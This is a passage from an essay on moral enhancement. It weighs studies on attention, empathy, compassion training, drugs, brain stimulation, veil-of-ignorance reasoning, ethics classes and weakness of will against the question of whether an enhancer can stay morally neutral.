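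This is reassuring for Anna, because anyone tracking her eye movements is unlikely to talk her out of her principles. But choosing what she sees may affect her judgements. *The role of attention and frames on third-party punishment and compensation choices* (Civai, Capraro and Polonio, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 1,157 people in total. In the game they played, player A has taken coins from player B, and the participant, as a bystander, can spend coins either to punish A or to compensate B. In one experiment, participants uncovered one player's total without knowing in advance whose it would be. They punished more often than they compensated when they saw the offender's total, but had no clear preference when they saw the victim's.

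The last experiment used what participants believed was real money and compared each person's choices when they saw only one total with their choices when they saw both. Seeing only the offender's total made people punish more, and seeing only the victim's made them punish less. In both cases they knew that A had taken coins from B. True but partial information was enough to change what they did, without any argument.

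Leaving people's attention alone is not necessarily safer for an enhancer, because their attention is already lopsided. When participants could choose which total to uncover, they chose the offender's more often, and they also punished more than they compensated. Evening this out would probably make people less punitive. In a game with two numbers, the fair solution is to show both. This is harder with the news, where somebody has to decide what to leave out.

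### Understanding, sharing and caring

People use "empathy" for at least three different abilities. One is understanding what another person thinks or feels, which psychologists call perspective-taking or cognitive empathy. Another is sharing the feeling, as when someone winces at another person's injury. The third is caring about the person and wanting things to go better for them, usually called sympathy, compassion or empathic concern. These can occur separately, since a skilled torturer may understand a victim's fear without sharing it or caring about it, and a good nurse may care about a patient's pain without feeling it herself.

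In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) include empathy among the abilities that make people's moral judgements more reliable, but exclude sympathy. Sympathy includes a desire to relieve suffering, so an enhancer who promotes it has already assumed that people should relieve suffering. They consider empathy more neutral because it is a way of understanding someone else's situation.

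Their example is torture. Someone who can appreciate what torture is like will weigh it more reliably against the prevention of terrorism or, if she thinks it is absolutely forbidden, better understand what makes it so. She doesn't need to have been tortured, since a serious effort of imagination should give her a reasonable idea of it.

The list of abilities comes from an early paper by John Rawls, who also wanted moral judges to react to other people's feelings as they would to their own. Schaefer and Savulescu drop this requirement because people react differently to the same things. A man who thinks homosexuality is immoral might say that if he were gay, he would deserve to suffer discrimination. He has imagined being gay but kept his own values, so he misses the harm that discrimination does to people who don't share them.

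In *Moral-Epistemic Enhancement* (2018), Norbert Paulo singles out perspective-taking as the capacity whose improvement people have least reason to dispute. A utilitarian needs it to know how much an action would hurt, and a contractualist, who thinks moral rules are those nobody could reasonably reject, needs it to know what other people would object to. Even a strict libertarian needs it to tell whether someone really consented.

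This seems right about justification, but less so about effect. In the torture example, the person who improves her empathy learns a lot about the prisoner. If she had practised empathising with the people a bomb would kill instead, she might have given more weight to preventing terrorism. Someone with unlimited time could imagine the position of everyone involved, but people with limited time have to start with somebody and may well not get to the others.

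Leaving out sympathy can also make moral judgements worse. Schaefer and Savulescu consider an objection based on Mark Twain's novel, in which Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to return his friend Jim, a runaway slave, to Jim's owner. On one reading, Huck thinks the better reasons are for turning Jim in, and only sympathy stops him. A more consistent Huck might have dismissed his friendship as a bias and handed Jim over. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that improving other abilities could help, since people may accept slavery because of false beliefs about race. That is plausible if Huck has years to read and learn, but he has to decide while he is travelling with Jim, and his sympathy leads him to the right answer sooner.

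Even so, an enhancer who included sympathy would face the same problem as one who installed altruism. Almost everyone favours altruism in general, but people disagree about what it requires. Anna agrees that famine is bad but doesn't think she is obliged to relieve it. Strengthening her desire to relieve suffering everywhere would push her towards accepting the obligation she disputes.

### Empathy for whom?

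These distinctions matter partly because empathy can make people less fair, as Batson, Klein and colleagues (1995) found in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness, who was on the waiting list of a charity for seriously ill children. They could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. About a third of the participants asked to stay objective moved her up the list, compared with about three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

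The experimenters had asked participants only to take Sheri's perspective, supposedly the undisputed ability, and this seems to have made them care about her as well. So understanding and caring are distinct in theory, but an enhancer would find it hard to increase one without the other. Most participants would presumably have agreed that a waiting list should be fair, but nobody was imagining the feelings of the other children on it.

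*Moral Neuroenhancement* describes the same pattern outside the laboratory. People react more strongly to one victim they can identify than to the greater suffering of people they can't. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that many people would send small donations for an operation to keep a six-year-old girl alive until Christmas, but far fewer would give money to prevent a slight rise in avoidable deaths across the hospitals of Massachusetts.

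Political sympathies can make empathy partial too. In *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*, Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) found that Americans who scored higher on empathic concern were more hostile to the opposing party. In an experiment with students, the more empathic ones were more willing to see a speaker from the other party silenced, and more amused to read that protesters had hurt a bystander who wanted to hear the speech. The researchers compared people who already differed in empathy, so this doesn't show that raising someone's empathy would make them more hostile. But someone who feels strongly for their own side has an obvious reason to be angry with its opponents.

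Advocates of moral enhancement suggested using the hormone oxytocin because early studies linked it to trust and generosity. But De Dreu and colleagues (2011) reported in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* that it increased people's favouritism towards their own group. Dutch men who had inhaled it were more willing to sacrifice a person with an Arab or German name than one with a Dutch name to save several others. However, oxytocin research has a poor record of replication. When Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated a well-known experiment on trust with several hundred people, they found no overall effect. They didn't test favouritism, but their result is a good reason not to rely much on small studies with the same nasal spray. *Moral Neuroenhancement* points out that any effect would also depend on the person's values, state of mind and situation.

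An exploratory result from Civai and colleagues suggests that empathy might strengthen the effect of attention. In the two experiments that revealed a total at random, people who were more prone to share others' feelings leaned further towards punishment after seeing the offender's total and further towards compensation after seeing the victim's. Empathy didn't consistently favour either response across the experiments. If this holds up, more empathic people are easier to sway by choosing what to show them, but they aren't necessarily kinder or harsher.

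In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom makes the general case against relying on empathy, by which he means sharing other people's feelings. He compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to point it at those who are near, attractive or like themselves. He recommends compassion, which doesn't require feeling another person's pain, and careful reasoning about how to help.

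One reply is that people who had never felt anything of what others feel might not see why suffering mattered, so they would have nothing to apply Bloom's careful reasoning to. Another, associated with the psychologist Jamil Zaki, is that people have some control over when they empathise. Empathy's narrow spotlight can be very useful if they point it in the right direction. This defends empathy well, but not its neutrality, because somebody has to decide where to point it. *Moral Neuroenhancement* recommends strengthening people's ability to control their own empathy, so that they feel it when it is morally desirable and suppress it when it isn't. That would be neutral only if the enhancer let them decide when it is desirable.

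Bloom's alternative, compassion, has a similar difficulty. As he uses the term, it is close to the sympathy that Schaefer and Savulescu leave out. He may be right that it is a better guide than sharing another person's pain, but it is less neutral.

### Training compassion, and a drug that changed verdicts

The best evidence that people can widen their concern by practice comes from trials of compassion training. The ReSource project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, trained roughly 300 German adults over nine months. One three-month module trained attention to the body and the present moment, another compassion, and another perspective-taking, so the researchers could compare kinds of training that meditation courses usually mix. Perspective-taking practice made people more accurate about what others were thinking, but generosity in tests such as donating money increased mainly after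 the compassion module.

The participants had volunteered for nine months of mental training, so they may have been unusually willing to change. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that caring more always means caring more narrowly. Such exercises often ask people to wish a loved one well, then to extend the same wishes to strangers and people they find difficult, which could correct some of the favouritism that Batson found. An earlier study from Singer's group also supports Bloom's distinction. Practice in sharing other people's pain made participants more distressed, and compassion training afterwards reversed this.

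However, wishing strangers well every morning is practice in goodwill as well as in noticing them. If Anna took the compassion module, she would spend three months rehearsing an attitude that is in tension with her view that strangers have no claim on her. The perspective-taking module would not create this tension. It is easier to defend as neutral, but it also seems to do less for generosity, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to improve people's conduct without taking sides.

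Drugs can also change moral judgements, though none was designed to teach a moral theory. In *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that enhances serotonin's action in the brain. The volunteers then judged cases in which someone could harm one person to save several others. Compared with a placebo, the drug made them more likely to call the harm forbidden, but only in emotionally vivid cases, such as pushing a man to his death to stop a runaway train. The effect was stronger in people who were already more empathic.

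A doctor might describe this as strengthening a capacity, the aversion to harming others, and most people would rather live among those who have plenty of it. But a utilitarian who thinks one should push the man would say the drug had made the volunteers worse at moral judgement, while a Kantian might say it had made them better. The doctor has no neutral way to decide who is right, and anyone who knows about this study can predict which way a prescription is likely to shift people's verdicts.

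Brain stimulation is currently much less predictable. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Darby and Pascual-Leone, 2017) reviewed 48 studies that stimulated the brain through the scalp and looked at morally relevant behaviour. In one, a current over the left side of the prefrontal cortex made people less willing to harm one person to save many. In another, a current over the middle of the prefrontal cortex made women, but not men, more willing to do so. The reviewers could not tell whether such currents changed people's aversion to harm or their concern for the greater number.

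The results of attempts to change empathy itself were no more consistent. Two teams applied a current of the same strength over the same part of the left prefrontal cortex for five minutes. People gave higher ratings of empathic pain in one experiment, but in the other they found it less unpleasant to see people in pain. Someone using these tools to enhance moral capacities could truthfully say they didn't know which conclusions they were promoting, but that is not a reason to use the tools. This claim would also be harder to make with better tools, because their results would be easier to foresee.

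### Whom Anna is led to notice

Suppose Anna hires a coach to improve her attention and empathy. The coach asks her to practise on her parents. She notices that her father has stopped going out and that her mother makes excuses for him. She starts visiting twice a week and pays for someone to help in the house. She is now probably surer than before that her duties lie at home rather than with distant strangers, and she has less money to spare for them.

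Now suppose the coach asks her to practise on the famine reports she usually scrolls past. She follows one village for three months and learns what a mother there does when there is food for only one child. She would then find it much harder to believe she owes these people nothing. Both courses would make her more observant and more accurate about other people, and the coach could teach both without mentioning obligations.

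Neither course determines Anna's answer. She thinks she owes strangers nothing because she hasn't harmed them, and details about hunger don't contradict that. She could finish the second course, give generously, and still maintain that she was being kind rather than meeting an obligation. Still, Batson's participants could also have stuck to the waiting list, and most of those who imagined Sheri's feelings did not. The people Anna is led to notice would largely determine what she does and probably, before long, what she thinks she ought to do.

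Instead of choosing whom Anna should think about, the coach could teach her to ask, whenever she makes a decision, who else it affects and whether she has considered them. This would pass the test of whether an opponent would have done the same, because even someone who believed that charity begins at home, and so would not have chosen the famine village, would have no good reason to keep Anna from finding out whom her decisions affect.

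Even this wouldn't have a neutral effect. Anna already thinks about her parents and friends, so almost everyone she has overlooked is a stranger, and answering the coach's question honestly will nearly always make her think about strangers. The coach can reasonably say that this results from whom Anna already thought about and how many people there are in the world, not from any plan to change her mind. Anna may still want to know, before she signs up, that most people who take the course end up giving more to strangers.

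## Reasoning and the removal of bias

Anna's coach had to choose whom Anna should practise on. A logic teacher seems to have an easier job, because a contradiction is an error whatever the subject. Schaefer and Savulescu rely on this point. They want jurors, ethics committees and voters to make correct moral judgements more often, and they think an enhancer can help without deciding in advance which judgements are correct.

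### Rawls's competent judges

The starting point is John Rawls's 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". Rawls wanted to find sound moral principles by collecting the considered judgements of competent judges, working out principles that would explain those judgements, and checking that the principles were reasonable. Competent judges, in his account, are intelligent, know the ordinary facts of life and the particular facts of the case, are willing to change their minds, and can imagine what is at stake for other people. Rawls couldn't choose judges for holding the right principles, since those were what he was looking for, and he insisted that a competent judge "must not be defined in terms of what he says".

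Schaefer and Savulescu adopt Rawls's idea of the competent judge but not the rest of his procedure. Anyone who assessed judges by their verdicts would already need to know which verdicts were right, and someone else would then have to assess that person. Schaefer and Savulescu revise Rawls's list into six capacities. Their example of a senator called Barney, who may have taken a bribe, can illustrate all six.

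Logical competence is the ability to draw valid conclusions and notice contradictions. Suppose one of Barney's supporters believes that every corrupt politician deserves punishment, that Barney is mildly corrupt, and that Barney doesn't deserve punishment because he does so much good. If she notices that these beliefs contradict each other, she knows at least one is wrong. Conceptual understanding is a clear grasp of what a moral idea covers and how much weight it has. Someone with a vague idea of corruption cannot tell whether accepting a free holiday is corrupt, and will apply the principle that corrupt politicians deserve punishment to the wrong cases.

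Empirical competence covers memory and factual knowledge. A voter who remembers what Barney did for a businessman the week after an envelope changed hands is more likely to be right about the bribe, and therefore about the punishment. Empathetic understanding helps her judge how badly Barney's favours hurt the people who lost out. Bias avoidance excludes irrelevant considerations, such as Barney's good looks, so that the relevant ones count for more. Openness is the willingness to revise one's views. Without it, people could find their mistakes using the other five capacities but not correct them.

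Somebody could have all six of these capacities and still be unreliable, and Schaefer and Savulescu don't claim otherwise. They leave out general intelligence because being good at sums has little to do with most moral questions. They treat help with akrasia as a useful supplement because it affects what people do more than what they judge.

### What logic leaves open

Suppose Anna believes three things:

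1. Nobody owes help to a person they haven't harmed.
2. If Anna found an unknown toddler face down in a paddling pool, she would owe it to him to lift him out.
3. Anna hasn't harmed the toddler.

Anna's three beliefs cannot all be true, but logic rules out only that combination and doesn't determine which belief she should revise. She could give up the first, and would then need some other reason for thinking that she owes nothing to people in a famine. She could give up the second and say that lifting the toddler out would be very kind but not something she owed him. She could dispute the third by arguing that walking away would itself harm him. Or she could amend the first to make an exception for emergencies right in front of her, which would require her to save the toddler but let her keep her savings.

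People can become more consistent in their moral judgments and yet, in a sense, move further apart. In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the train's path. Bartels (2008) notes that people tend to accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man. A common explanation is that they distinguish between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) found that people who considered both problems together tended to abandon this distinction. Some then accepted sacrificing one person in both cases, as a utilitarian would, while others rejected it in both.

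### Garbage in, garbage out

People who reason well from terrible premises reach terrible conclusions more reliably than people who reason badly from them. An inquisitor who believes that burning heretics saves souls is more dangerous if he follows that belief to its logical conclusion. Schaefer and Savulescu call this objection "garbage in, garbage out". Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps a runaway slave against his own principles and might have acted worse if he had reasoned more logically.

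They mainly reply, as in Huck's case, that an enhancer would improve all six capacities, and the other capacities would correct the premises. They add that better knowledge and empathy would help with many moral disputes. For example, people who argue about sexism mostly agree that it is bad but disagree about how much of it there is and how much harm it does.

The reply is convincing for premises that depend on facts. But it's hard to see what fact would refute Anna's principle that nobody owes help to a person they haven't harmed. She could learn everything there is to know about famine, imagine it vividly, and be quite willing to change her mind, but still think that helping is optional. Schaefer and Savulescu rightly point out that even deep values can turn out to be incoherent or ill-informed, but if Anna's values survive this examination, the procedure provides no further grounds for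 rejecting them. The same would be true of the values of a coherent, well-informed person who was much worse than Anna.

They also have a reply that doesn't depend on the other capacities. Even if people who find a contradiction are as likely to correct it in the wrong direction as in the right one, they replace a set of beliefs that was certainly wrong with one that might be right, so in that respect they become more reliable.

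This gain is modest. Suppose exactly one of Anna's three beliefs is false, and she resolves the contradiction by reversing one of them. If she reverses the false one, she is right about everything, but if she reverses a true one, she has two false beliefs. If both outcomes are equally likely, her chance of being right about all three rises from zero to a half, but her average number of false beliefs is still one. If she picked one of the three at random, the average would rise to one and a third. A juror delivers one verdict, not a complete moral outlook, so the number of false beliefs seems to matter more than the chance of having none. By this measure, becoming consistent makes people more reliable only if they are more likely than not to reverse the false belief.

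Schaefer and Savulescu see no good reason to think that people systematically choose badly. One possible reason to think so is that people give up whichever belief would require the most sacrifice to keep. Making an exception for paddling pools would require almost nothing of Anna, whereas abandoning her principle might cost her a tenth of her income. Schaefer and Savulescu would answer that self-interest is a bias, and that bias avoidance is already on the list. Their defence therefore relies heavily on being able to say what a bias is.

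### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as taking into account factors that aren't relevant to the moral judgement in question. An employer who marks applicants down for their surnames is biased in this sense. But which factors are irrelevant is itself a moral question. They accept this, but say that excluding a factor doesn't determine the judgement, so an employer who ignores surnames can still hire any of the applicants.

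People disagree about whether partiality to compatriots is a bias. Suppose an American donor can pay to cure either one American of blindness or two people in India. Some people think nationality is as irrelevant to this choice as a surname. Others think citizens owe each other more because they share institutions and depend on one another, much as relatives do. If the enhancer classes nationality as a bias and removes its influence, nothing is left to favour the American, and the donor will cure the two people in India. Classing nationality as a bias therefore determines the donor's conclusion.

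Schaefer and Savulescu offer a narrower definition for anyone who finds the first one too partisan. People are biased when they take into account factors that they themselves consider irrelevant. A donor who thinks nationality shouldn't matter is biased if he keeps choosing American charities because the people in the photographs look like his family. This definition doesn't count a donor as biased if he has thought about it and believes that compatriots come first. The enhancer can point out the inconsistency to the first donor and leave the second alone.

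A drawback of this definition is that it doesn't count a consistent racist as biased. Someone who sincerely believes that white people matter more, and judges accordingly, is following his own standards. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that such people are now fairly rare, because most racism consists in letting race influence one's judgement while believing that it shouldn't. For consistent racists, an enhancer could still use the facts about race and a clearer understanding of fairness. Consistent racists may be rare in most modern societies, but they would not be rare in a slave society, so the narrower definition is least useful where a prejudice is most socially accepted.

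An enhancer who wants to stay neutral should probably still help people live up to their own standards, and rely on the other capacities to deal with the racist. A nationalist and a cosmopolitan could both agree to provide this help, so it passes the test of whether an opponent would have done the same. But it doesn't guarantee any particular result. When the first donor learns that he has been favouring Americans, he may start giving to India, or he may decide that he was right to favour them and change his standard instead.

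### Behind the veil of ignorance

One well-known way to remove bias is to ignore the information that causes it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether a short exercise of this kind changes moral judgements.

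In the footbridge version, participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, and said what they would selfishly want to happen. They would have a five in six chance of living if someone pushed the man, and a one in six chance if nobody did. Participants then judged the ordinary version of the problem, and were more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had not done this exercise first.

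The exercise involves numbers, probabilities and imagining oneself in other people's places, any of which might have caused the shift. The researchers therefore gave 735 people a version about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which is the impartial figure. The other did the same kind of sum with a nine in ten chance. The impartial group was more likely to approve of cars that save the pedestrians, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain the result.

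Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, used the same method on a more realistic problem from the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Someone with an even chance of being either patient would live to 52.5 on average if the older one gets it, and to 72.5 if the younger one does. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, the exercise made participants more willing to save the younger patient. Older participants changed most, from opposing this to favouring it.

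Most people agree that a policy on ventilators shouldn't depend on the age of whoever is writing it, so the exercise seems to have removed a real bias here. But it also removed the idea, which some people hold, that whoever arrives first has a fair claim to the ventilator. Behind the veil, participants say only what they would want for themselves, and someone who wants to live as long as possible has no reason to care who came first.

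The same problem arises with favoring compatriots. In another of the 2019 experiments, participants chose between two real charities. For the same amount of money, one could cure two people in India of blindness and the other could cure one person in the United States. Participants who had first imagined that they could be any of the three people were more likely to choose the charity helping people in India. Someone who thinks compatriots come first can object that the exercise left nationality out, so it didn't show them they were wrong.

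In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take these findings as further support for consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, but it's not obvious that they are. The equal odds come from the economist John Harsanyi, who used them to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls didn't let his imaginary choosers know their odds, and he thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. When people have equal odds and want to survive, saving the greater number is almost bound to look attractive.

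Veils of ignorance designed differently can favour different principles. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* reports experiments in which participants chose how an AI assistant should help the members of a group. Those who didn't know their place in the group were more likely to want it to help the worst-off first. A veil can make people more impartial, but whoever designs it has a good deal of influence over which principles they favour.

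### A better reasoner or a new argument?

People who change their minds after an ethics class may have become better at reasoning, or they may have heard a good argument. Only better reasoning would be an improvement in a capacity. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on such classes, with 1,332 students at a Californian university. About half the students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article by Peter Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to effective charities.

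Afterwards, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Students mostly bought somewhat less meat, and almost nobody became a vegetarian.

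This is impressive for a single class, but better reasoning probably didn't cause it. Both groups spent the same time analysing a philosophical argument. If the practice had made them better reasoners, and better reasoners eat less meat, the charity group should have cut down too. The students seem to have responded to something specific to the class on meat, which had no reading presenting the other side and was taught entirely by vegetarians.

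Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to find out which part of a class on meat ethics changes students' opinions. They taught the class to 730 students and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. Opinions also shifted among students whose teachers had told them that they ate meat. So neither the film nor a vegetarian teacher seems necessary, which makes it more plausible that the argument itself, or the facts in it, caused much of the change. The class still presented an argument for one conclusion, and the researchers chose the topic partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree, so any effect would probably go in one direction.

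Singer's article, which argues for roughly what Anna denies, was less successful. In the first experiment, the students who read it were less inclined to avoid luxuries than those who had read about meat. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

Other experiments try to make people more reflective without giving them any moral arguments. Many use the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) found that people who took this test before judging moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than people who took it afterwards. This suggests that prompting people to reflect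 can favour one moral view over another, even without moral arguments.

In *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, however, Byrd and Conway (2019) measured people's inclination to reject harm separately from their inclination to maximise good results. People who did well on arithmetical puzzles like the bat and ball were more inclined to maximise good results, but people who did well on logical puzzles were more inclined both to maximise good results and to reject harm. Reflection therefore doesn't push moral judgments in a single direction, and an enhancer who trained people with arithmetic might get different verdicts from one who trained them with logic. But the study compared people who already differed, and didn't test training.

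Asking people to think harder sometimes changes nothing. An influential study suggested that people become more moderate when they have to explain step by step how a policy they support would work, because they discover how little they understand it. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered attempts to repeat this result, with 306, 405 and 343 people, none of which found the main effects. But a small amount of information can change people's choices a great deal. In an experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*, spelling out every consequence of both options multiplied the odds of choosing to sacrifice one person to save five by nearly 20, enough to turn an even split into 95% in favor.

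Paxton, Ungar and Greene also ran an experiment that comes closer to separating reasoning from argument. Participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex, and then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had to take extra time to think before answering. This is a good sign that they were using a capacity, because it depends on how people respond to the quality of an argument rather than on which verdict they reach. An enhancer could test Anna in the same way, with strong and weak arguments both for and against giving. If a course had improved her reasoning, weak arguments on either side should persuade her less than before.

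### Clever partisans

People might also use better reasoning to defend what they already believe. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave each of 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary study of either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Both versions used the same numbers, which the researchers had chosen so that the obvious ways of reading the table gave the wrong answer.

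Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table about imaginary German towns. Support for Islamic extremism rose in 75% of the towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms (181 towns, against 61 where it fell) and in 84% of the towns that hadn't changed their rules (87, against 17). Someone who looked only at the towns with relaxed rules could mistake the figures for evidence against the change.

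In the original experiment, people who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the handgun ban problem, participants did better when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the full calculation only when the obvious answer is unwelcome. If this is right, teaching everyone statistics could make political disagreements worse.

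The general bias has been replicated, but the extra bias among numerate people mostly has not. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, an early attempt to repeat the experiment, found only the general bias. In emails that Gelman (2018) published on his blog, Kahan objected that such studies were too small or too different from the original to count as failed replications. But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more studies that didn't find the extra bias, including one from 2023 that took concerns about earlier replications into account. Gustafsson and colleagues mention one that supports it. Numeracy probably doesn't make people more partisan, but it doesn't seem to make them less partisan either.

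This is a problem for Schaefer and Savulescu, who assume that people aren't systematically wrong when they correct their beliefs. If people find it easier to see the flaws in evidence against their own side, two opponents could each remove many errors and keep the ones that matter most to their dispute. Logical competence alone would not fix this, so much again depends on bias avoidance. Nearly everyone would disown this bias, though, since hardly anybody thinks their politics should affect how they read a table of data.

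Gustafsson and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing the bias. In one experiment, they showed participants the table again with an explanation of how to calculate the percentages, and the bias shrank only slightly. In the other, they printed the percentages in the table, and the bias shrank substantially. An enhancer could do this part of the calculation for people without taking sides, because the percentages are the same whoever benefits from them, but readers would be no better at interpreting the next table.

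## Impulse control: acting on one's own judgement

Attention, empathy and reasoning help people reach a moral judgement, and impulse control helps them act on it. Suppose Tom thinks he owes a tenth of his income to people in extreme poverty. He means to send it every month but spends most of it in restaurants. A pill that helped him resist the restaurants wouldn't change his views about what he owes. It would help him act on whatever moral views he already had, whereas a machine that blocked wrongful acts would need somebody to specify which acts were wrong.

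Tom suffers from akrasia, meaning that he acts against his own conscious opinion about what would be best, all things considered. As Schaefer explains, the standard is the person's own, so a bank robber who loses his nerve at the door can be akratic too. This makes helping people meet the standard look more neutral than teaching them empathy or logic. A utilitarian and a libertarian could agree to help Tom without settling what anybody owes to strangers. Schaefer adds that the help may make people more autonomous, since they gain control over the course of their lives.

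### Two ways to help Tom

One of Schaefer's two routes is to reduce weakness of will in general, so that Tom acts on his considered judgements more often, whether they concern charity, his diet or his temper. The other is to change the particular desires that stop him from doing so. Tom might take a drug that made expensive meals less tempting, or increase his sympathy for strangers, like the television viewer in Douglas's example.

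Changing Tom's desires looks like direct enhancement, since it aims at a particular moral conclusion. Schaefer allows it because the conclusion is Tom's own, so nobody else's will replaces his. The state may permit such treatments and perhaps fund research into them, but nobody may press Tom to take one. The treatment doesn't change Tom's opinions, so society doesn't lose a dissenter. Schaefer also expects volunteers to be good candidates, since few people would undergo an invasive treatment to act on a judgement they held only weakly.

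That last point seems doubtful, because strong conviction is poor evidence of being right. An inquisitor who felt sorry for heretics might be among the first to ask for a drug to suppress his pity. It is also hard to keep outside values out. A state that paid for research into a cure for stinginess, but not into a cure for pity, would favour some moral judgements over others. And a young man whose church has taught him that homosexuality is a sin might ask for a drug to suppress his desires. Schaefer's condition rules out pressure to take the drug, but not the years of pressure that formed his judgement.

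With a stronger will, the inquisitor would still feel pity and might one day wonder whether it was justified. If he got rid of the pity, he would lose the feeling most likely to make him reconsider. Changing desires may therefore make mistakes harder to correct, though it is easier to defend as a matter of consent.

### The scoundrel and the runaway's friend

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that self-control and calm reflection are useful for many purposes but not good without qualification, because without a good will they can become extremely bad. He writes that a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes. A hot-tempered man may attack his enemy in a crowded pub, where people can pull him off, whereas a cool one waits until the enemy is alone.

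Huckleberry Finn is a harder case than Kant's scoundrel, who has bad aims, because Huck is trying to do the right thing. By the standards he has learned, that means turning Jim in, and when he can't do it he blames his own weakness. Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats the episode as a contest between a bad morality and sympathy, which sympathy wins. Huck never decides that slavery is wrong. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. If he had had more self-control, Jim would probably have gone back to his owner.

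*Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply, points out that Bennett thinks sympathy can also conflict with good moralities, and that he considers even a welcome victory of sympathy over morality a victory of irrationality over reason. He doesn't conclude that sympathy should always win. A parent who can't bear to hold a crying child still for an injection is also giving in to sympathy.

Schaefer considers the objection that weakness of will is as likely to lead to right actions as to wrong ones, in which case reducing it wouldn't make anyone more reliable. He replies that Huck's case is striking because it is unusual, and somewhat contrived because it comes from a novel. He expects most real cases to look more like Tom's, because a considered judgement takes in a wider range of considerations than an impulse does, and the person has at least compared some arguments before reaching it.

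This is plausible for restaurants, but less so for Huck. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck's reluctance was a response to a good moral reason, because he had come to see Jim as a person much like himself. If so, his impulse reflected something that his considered judgement had left out. Bennett discusses Huck alongside a real case, that of Heinrich Himmler, who in 1943 praised SS leaders for having stuck it out among hundreds of corpses and remained decent. If any of those men felt an urge to stop, they would have done better to follow it.

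To support his reply, Schaefer would need a representative sample of occasions on which people acted against their judgement, not just the occasions that come to mind. Someone would also have to say how often the judgement was right, but Schaefer doesn't let indirect enhancers assess results by their own moral views. Restricting the sample to cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as drunk driving, might not solve this, because almost everyone respectable in Huck's society would have agreed that he ought to turn Jim in.

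Counting cases wouldn't be enough either. Schaefer says an enhancement must at least improve people's conduct more often than it worsens it, and leaves open whether the improvement should come three times out of five or seven out of nine. Suppose stronger wills prevented sixty broken promises and forty acts of mercy towards runaway slaves. Conduct would have improved three times out of five, but the result would be terrible.

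### Pills and practice

So far there is little evidence that anyone can strengthen the will on demand. An early study, *Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders*, gave 34 people sertraline, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Among the 20 who completed three months, impulsivity scores fell by 35% and anger scores by 63%. The study had no placebo group, and everyone knew they were taking the drug.

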